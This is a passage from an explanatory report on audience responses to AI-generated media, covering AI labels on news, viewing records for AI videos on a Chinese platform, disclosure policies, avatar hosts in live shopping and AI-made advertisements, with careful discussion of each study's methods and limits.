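Looking for labels may also seem pointless if they are rare. In the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 77% of people used news every day, but only 19% said they saw an AI label on news every day. The share who reported seeing labels daily ranged from 6% in the United Kingdom to 33% in Japan. Some people probably didn't notice or remember labels that were there.

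Surveys have the same difficulty measuring how much AI people see. In Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes*, from May 2026, 80% of respondents said they saw AI on social media at least sometimes, including 20% who said they always saw it. Their answers leave out AI they didn't notice and include real videos they mistook for AI. In a feed with few synthetic clips, those mistakes could account for most of what people report as AI.

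People keep using platforms where they expect to find fakes, even when fakes worry them. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers 97,520 people in 48 markets. Concern about what is real and what is fake online rose by four percentage points in a year, to 62%. Meanwhile, the share of people who got news from social media and video networks rose by three points, to 54%, although only 22% trusted the news they found there. The institute attributes this to people putting convenience before confidence, since they open the app to see their friends or be entertained and come across news while they are there.

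### Viewing records from a Chinese platform

A platform's own records show what people watched without relying on their memory. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. It doesn't name the platform, but four of the ten authors work at Kuaishou, and the paper cites Kuaishou's financial results for the platform's spending on AI.

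The data came from the platform's Local Life channel. In early 2024 the platform gave the channel's creators a tool for making videos with AI. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35% of active creators used it, and videos made with it were about 30% of the channel's total.

A simple comparison of AI-made and human-made videos would be misleading, because different people make them and different people watch them. Shi and colleagues therefore used matching, which pairs each viewing of an AI video with a very similar viewing of a human-made one:

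1. They took 12 million viewings of each kind from April and May 2025, all from the main feed, where the platform's recommendation system chooses what appears.
2. The two viewings in a pair had to agree exactly on the viewer's sex, age group and city, the creator's city and category, the date of the upload and the time of day.
3. Among the viewings that met those conditions, they chose the one closest in other respects, such as how much AI and human-made video the viewer had recently watched, and how many followers, uploads and plays the creator had.

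This produced 47,288 pairs. The researchers then compared how often showing a video led to a "valid view", in which someone watched for at least seven seconds, or to the end if the video was shorter. The rate was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos. The share of showings watched to the end was 2.7 points lower, and people typically watched for about 0.2 seconds less.

AI videos had a median length of 20 seconds, against 26 for human-made ones, and the matching didn't correct for this. A shorter video is easier to finish, so the lower completion rate probably understates how much less people liked the AI videos. Total viewing time probably overstates it, because a shorter video can't be watched for as long without replaying it. The valid-view rate is the fairest of the three measures, since most videos of both kinds were well over seven seconds long.

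Creators who used AI made up for the weaker response by posting more. Shi and colleagues matched 2,497 creators who had just started using the tool with 2,497 who never used it. The AI users typically posted about four more videos over the two months, and the two groups had similar total numbers of valid and completed views. A substantial part of the AI users' audience still came from their human-made videos.

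In a separate comparison of 178,854 matched pairs of videos, the platform's recommendation system also showed AI videos to fewer people and stopped promoting them about two days sooner. A viewer who skips an AI video can therefore reduce how often other people see it, even without knowing that AI made it.

### How far the Chinese result reaches

The records don't separate videos with synthetic people from other AI videos. A restaurant's AI video might have an avatar as its host, or show photographs of noodles with a computer-generated voice. Avatars could have done as well as human hosts, with dull slideshows accounting for the entire 7.6-point gap, or they could have done much worse. Results from one channel for local services are also a poor guide to comedy, lessons or news.

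Shi and colleagues counted a video as AI-made only if its metadata showed that it came from the platform's own tool. To check this method, they ran an outside detector on a small sample, and it flagged 69% of the tool's videos as AI and 24% of the others. They conclude that the others were mostly human-made, which is probably right, but the 24% could be false alarms or videos from other AI tools. If the detector raised no false alarms and caught 69% of all AI videos, about 35% of the "human-made" group would be AI. If viewers also skipped those videos as often as the tool's, the true gap in skip rates would be about 12 points rather than 7.6.

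The matched pairs also cover an unusual set of viewers and make up about 0.4% of the AI viewings in the sample. In the previous two weeks, these viewers had watched an average of little more than a minute of AI videos and about 14 minutes of human-made ones. People who watch AI videos for hours are largely missing from the comparison, and they may like AI videos more than these viewers do.

Matching can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure. Shi and colleagues calculated that to explain away the valid-view gap, a hidden factor would need to be far more influential than any they had measured. But the measured factors describe viewers and creators, not the videos themselves. A tool that writes weak scripts could produce the whole gap, even if viewers don't mind AI itself.

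The authors' ties to the platform are a reason for caution about some of their conclusions. They report that the growth of AI videos did no measurable harm to overall viewing because the recommendation system limited their reach, a finding that favors a platform that has invested in AI. The main result, that viewers responded worse to videos from the company's own tool, is less favorable to it. Outsiders would need access to the records to check either claim.

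### Viewing after a disclosure policy

In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when a video platform introduced a policy on disclosing AI. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change after the policy in categories where AI videos were common with the change in categories where they were rare.

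Suppose that average plays fell from 1,000 to 800 in a category full of AI videos, and from 1,000 to 950 in a category with hardly any. Researchers would assume that the first category would have lost 50 plays anyway, perhaps because of the season, and attribute the other 150 to the policy. This works only if the two categories would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which would not be true if viewers were already getting tired of AI videos.

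Li and colleagues found that plays and likes of AI videos generally fell after the policy. But labelled AI videos did better than unlabelled ones, whether the creator or the platform had applied the label. Li and colleagues suggest that openness reduces viewers' distrust.

Selection could produce the second result even if labels put viewers off. Suppose there are 100 polished AI videos that would each get 1,000 plays without a label, and 100 crude ones that would each get 400. A label reduces any video's plays by 10%. Creators of polished videos have a reputation to protect, so 80 of those videos carry a label, compared with 20 of the crude ones.

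- The labelled videos average 792 plays (80 with 900 and 20 with 360).
- The unlabelled videos average 520 plays (20 with 1,000 and 80 with 400).

The labelled videos get about 50% more plays, even though every label did harm. We would also expect this kind of pattern from the model by Wu and colleagues, in which creators disclose when a label would do them little harm. The labelled group should therefore contain many videos whose viewers don't mind AI, such as openly fantastic animations. Identifying the unlabelled AI videos can skew the comparison further, because the easiest ones to recognise are likely to be the crudest.

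Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary and leave this problem, which economists call endogeneity, to future research. A platform could settle it by showing the label on each AI video to a random half of its viewers. Both groups would then see the same videos from the same creators, so any difference in plays would come from the label.

The overall fall in plays is better supported than the comparison between labelled and unlabelled videos, but it doesn't show that the policy failed. A successful policy would reduce plays if people who dislike AI videos used the labels to avoid them. Plays could also have fallen because the platform had begun to recommend AI videos less.

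### Watching without approving or knowing

If three people each watch 30 seconds of the kettle video, the platform records three identical views. Yet one may believe the presenter is a real woman, another may know she is an avatar and like her manner, and the third may suspect something and be studying her hands. In Du and You's experiment on virtual influencers, longer looks were not a sign of approval.

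Watching an avatar shows that a viewer accepts avatars only if the viewer knows it isn't a real presenter. The Chinese viewing records and the play counts after the disclosure policy don't include what viewers believed, so they can't show how many people knowingly watched AI.

People can also watch things they don't approve of. A feed starts the next video by itself, and a viewer may stay for ten seconds out of curiosity or disbelief and then regret it. Skipping is just as ambiguous. Someone may scroll past a video about cleaning kettles because theirs is already clean.

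Another reason viewing records can't replace surveys is that they miss opinions that don't affect what people watch. A person might enjoy an avatar's lessons, learn from them and still think the school should have said it was an avatar. The 19% figure for comfort with artificial presenters and the records of people watching AI videos to the end therefore measure different things, and neither shows that the other is wrong.

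Platforms could connect surveys to viewing records by asking a random sample of viewers, right after a video, whether they thought the person in it was real and whether they wanted to see more like it. Researchers could then compare the answers with what those viewers did next.

### AI hosts in live shopping

Sales are better evidence of approval, at least of the product, than views are, because buying something costs money. In live shopping, viewers buy goods while a host demonstrates them on a live video stream. Some Chinese retailers have replaced the host with an avatar.

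*AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses real sales data to study AI avatars. According to *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (UBC News, University of British Columbia, 2025), the researchers first examined 328 products from a fashion retailer on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site. Avatars promoted 72 of the products, human hosts promoted 74, and 182 had no host. The researchers compared sales before and after the retailer introduced the avatars.

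Human hosts raised sales significantly, while avatars did only slightly better than no host. The retailer didn't assign products to hosts at random, so it may have given the human hosts the products it expected to do well. Comparing each product with its own earlier sales accounts for lasting differences in popularity, but not for changes in demand, such as when a coat comes into season.

The second part was a randomised experiment with an online grocer. The researchers started with a simple cartoon-like avatar and added features to it. Letting it answer viewers' questions in real time increased the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. A prize draw raised the number sold by 17% and revenue by 70%. A more human voice and a more realistic appearance helped less. Only the avatar that answered questions sold as much as human hosts did.

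Viewers had little reason to mistake a cartoon for a person, so its sales didn't depend on deceiving them. The gain from answering questions suggests that much of a host's value is in practical help, such as telling a buyer how many people a packet of dumplings will feed. Answering in real time might also make a realistic avatar seem more like a live person, and the sales figures can't separate the two effects. *Who Sells Better?* likewise found that a highly realistic digital presenter outsold a cartoon one, partly because it made viewers feel more positive.

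Sellers' own figures are more impressive. In June 2025, avatars of the Chinese entrepreneur and live-shopping host Luo Yonghao and his co-host presented a broadcast on the shopping platform of the Chinese technology company Baidu. TechBriefly's *AI avatars disrupt China's livestreaming e-commerce market* (2025) reports sales of 55 million yuan (about $7.6 million) in just over six hours.

That total has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the real Luo would have sold with the same products, discounts and publicity. It also doesn't show how many customers returned what they bought, or would tune in again once the novelty had gone. Both avatars were digital copies of well-known people whose followers already trusted them. An invented host would have no such following, so the result is weak evidence about synthetic people.

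Retailers might keep using avatars even if they sold poorly, because avatars are cheap and never need a break. An expert in Asia News Network's *In China, digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (2025) names lower costs as their biggest advantage. In an invented example, a human host earns a shop 400 yuan an hour, costs 200 and works for six hours, leaving 1,200 yuan a day. An avatar that earns only 100 yuan an hour and costs 10 would leave 2,160 yuan if it ran for 24 hours. The shop would choose the avatar even though it sold a quarter as much per hour. As with the AI videos on the Chinese platform, the number of avatars people see reflects running costs as well as how much viewers like them.

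### AI-made people in advertisements

The largest set of records on AI-made advertisements comes from Taboola, which places advertisements on publishers' websites and offers advertisers an AI tool for making them. Researchers from Columbia, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and the Technical University of Munich studied these records, but AdNews' *Study* (2026) says that Taboola commissioned the research, so it falls somewhere between independent research and a seller's own figures.

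People clicked on 0.76% of the AI-made advertisements they saw and 0.65% of the human-made ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers applied their strictest statistical controls, so it probably reflected which companies used AI and what they were selling. The researchers used 4,633 advertisements by 202 brands from one month in late 2023 for that stricter comparison, according to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*.

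Whether an advertisement looked AI-made mattered more. The Technical University of Munich reports that AI advertisements that people took for human work got the most clicks, ahead of both human-made ones and AI ones that looked artificial. Advertisements that looked AI-made did worse whether or not AI had made them, according to Marketing-Interactive. A human designer who uses vivid colours could therefore lose clicks because viewers mistake the work for AI, much as a creator with retouched skin could lose viewers' trust.

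Netzer reports in *It does not look like AI* that pictures with larger faces looked less like AI to viewers. But AI produced larger faces than human designers did, partly because of Taboola's own rules and advice on pictures. A large, clear face in an AI-made picture often belongs to no real person, so some of the most successful advertisements may have been ones where viewers mistook a synthetic person for a real one.

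The click records can't confirm this, because they don't show what each person thought of the face before clicking. The researchers compared different advertisements, not versions of the same advertisement with a real and a synthetic person, so better design may explain the clicks. All the faces were still pictures, so the results may not apply to a moving presenter.

Other figures for "AI ads" involve no people. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports a click rate of 0.98% for AI-made pictures on Instagram, against 0.65% for a professional designer's. The AI produced backgrounds of natural scenery for a company that organises outdoor activities, and the researchers used a system designed to find the best-performing pictures. The result therefore doesn't show whether a synthetic presenter would attract more clicks.

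A more recent study, Peruta (2026) in *Research*, reports that AI-made advertisements did worse than human-made ones among 3,000 American consumers, even when people couldn't tell which were which. Dislike of AI is a poor explanation, because people have to suspect that an advertisement is AI-made before they can hold that against the advertiser. The AI advertisements may have been less interesting, in which case hiding the AI wouldn't have helped them.
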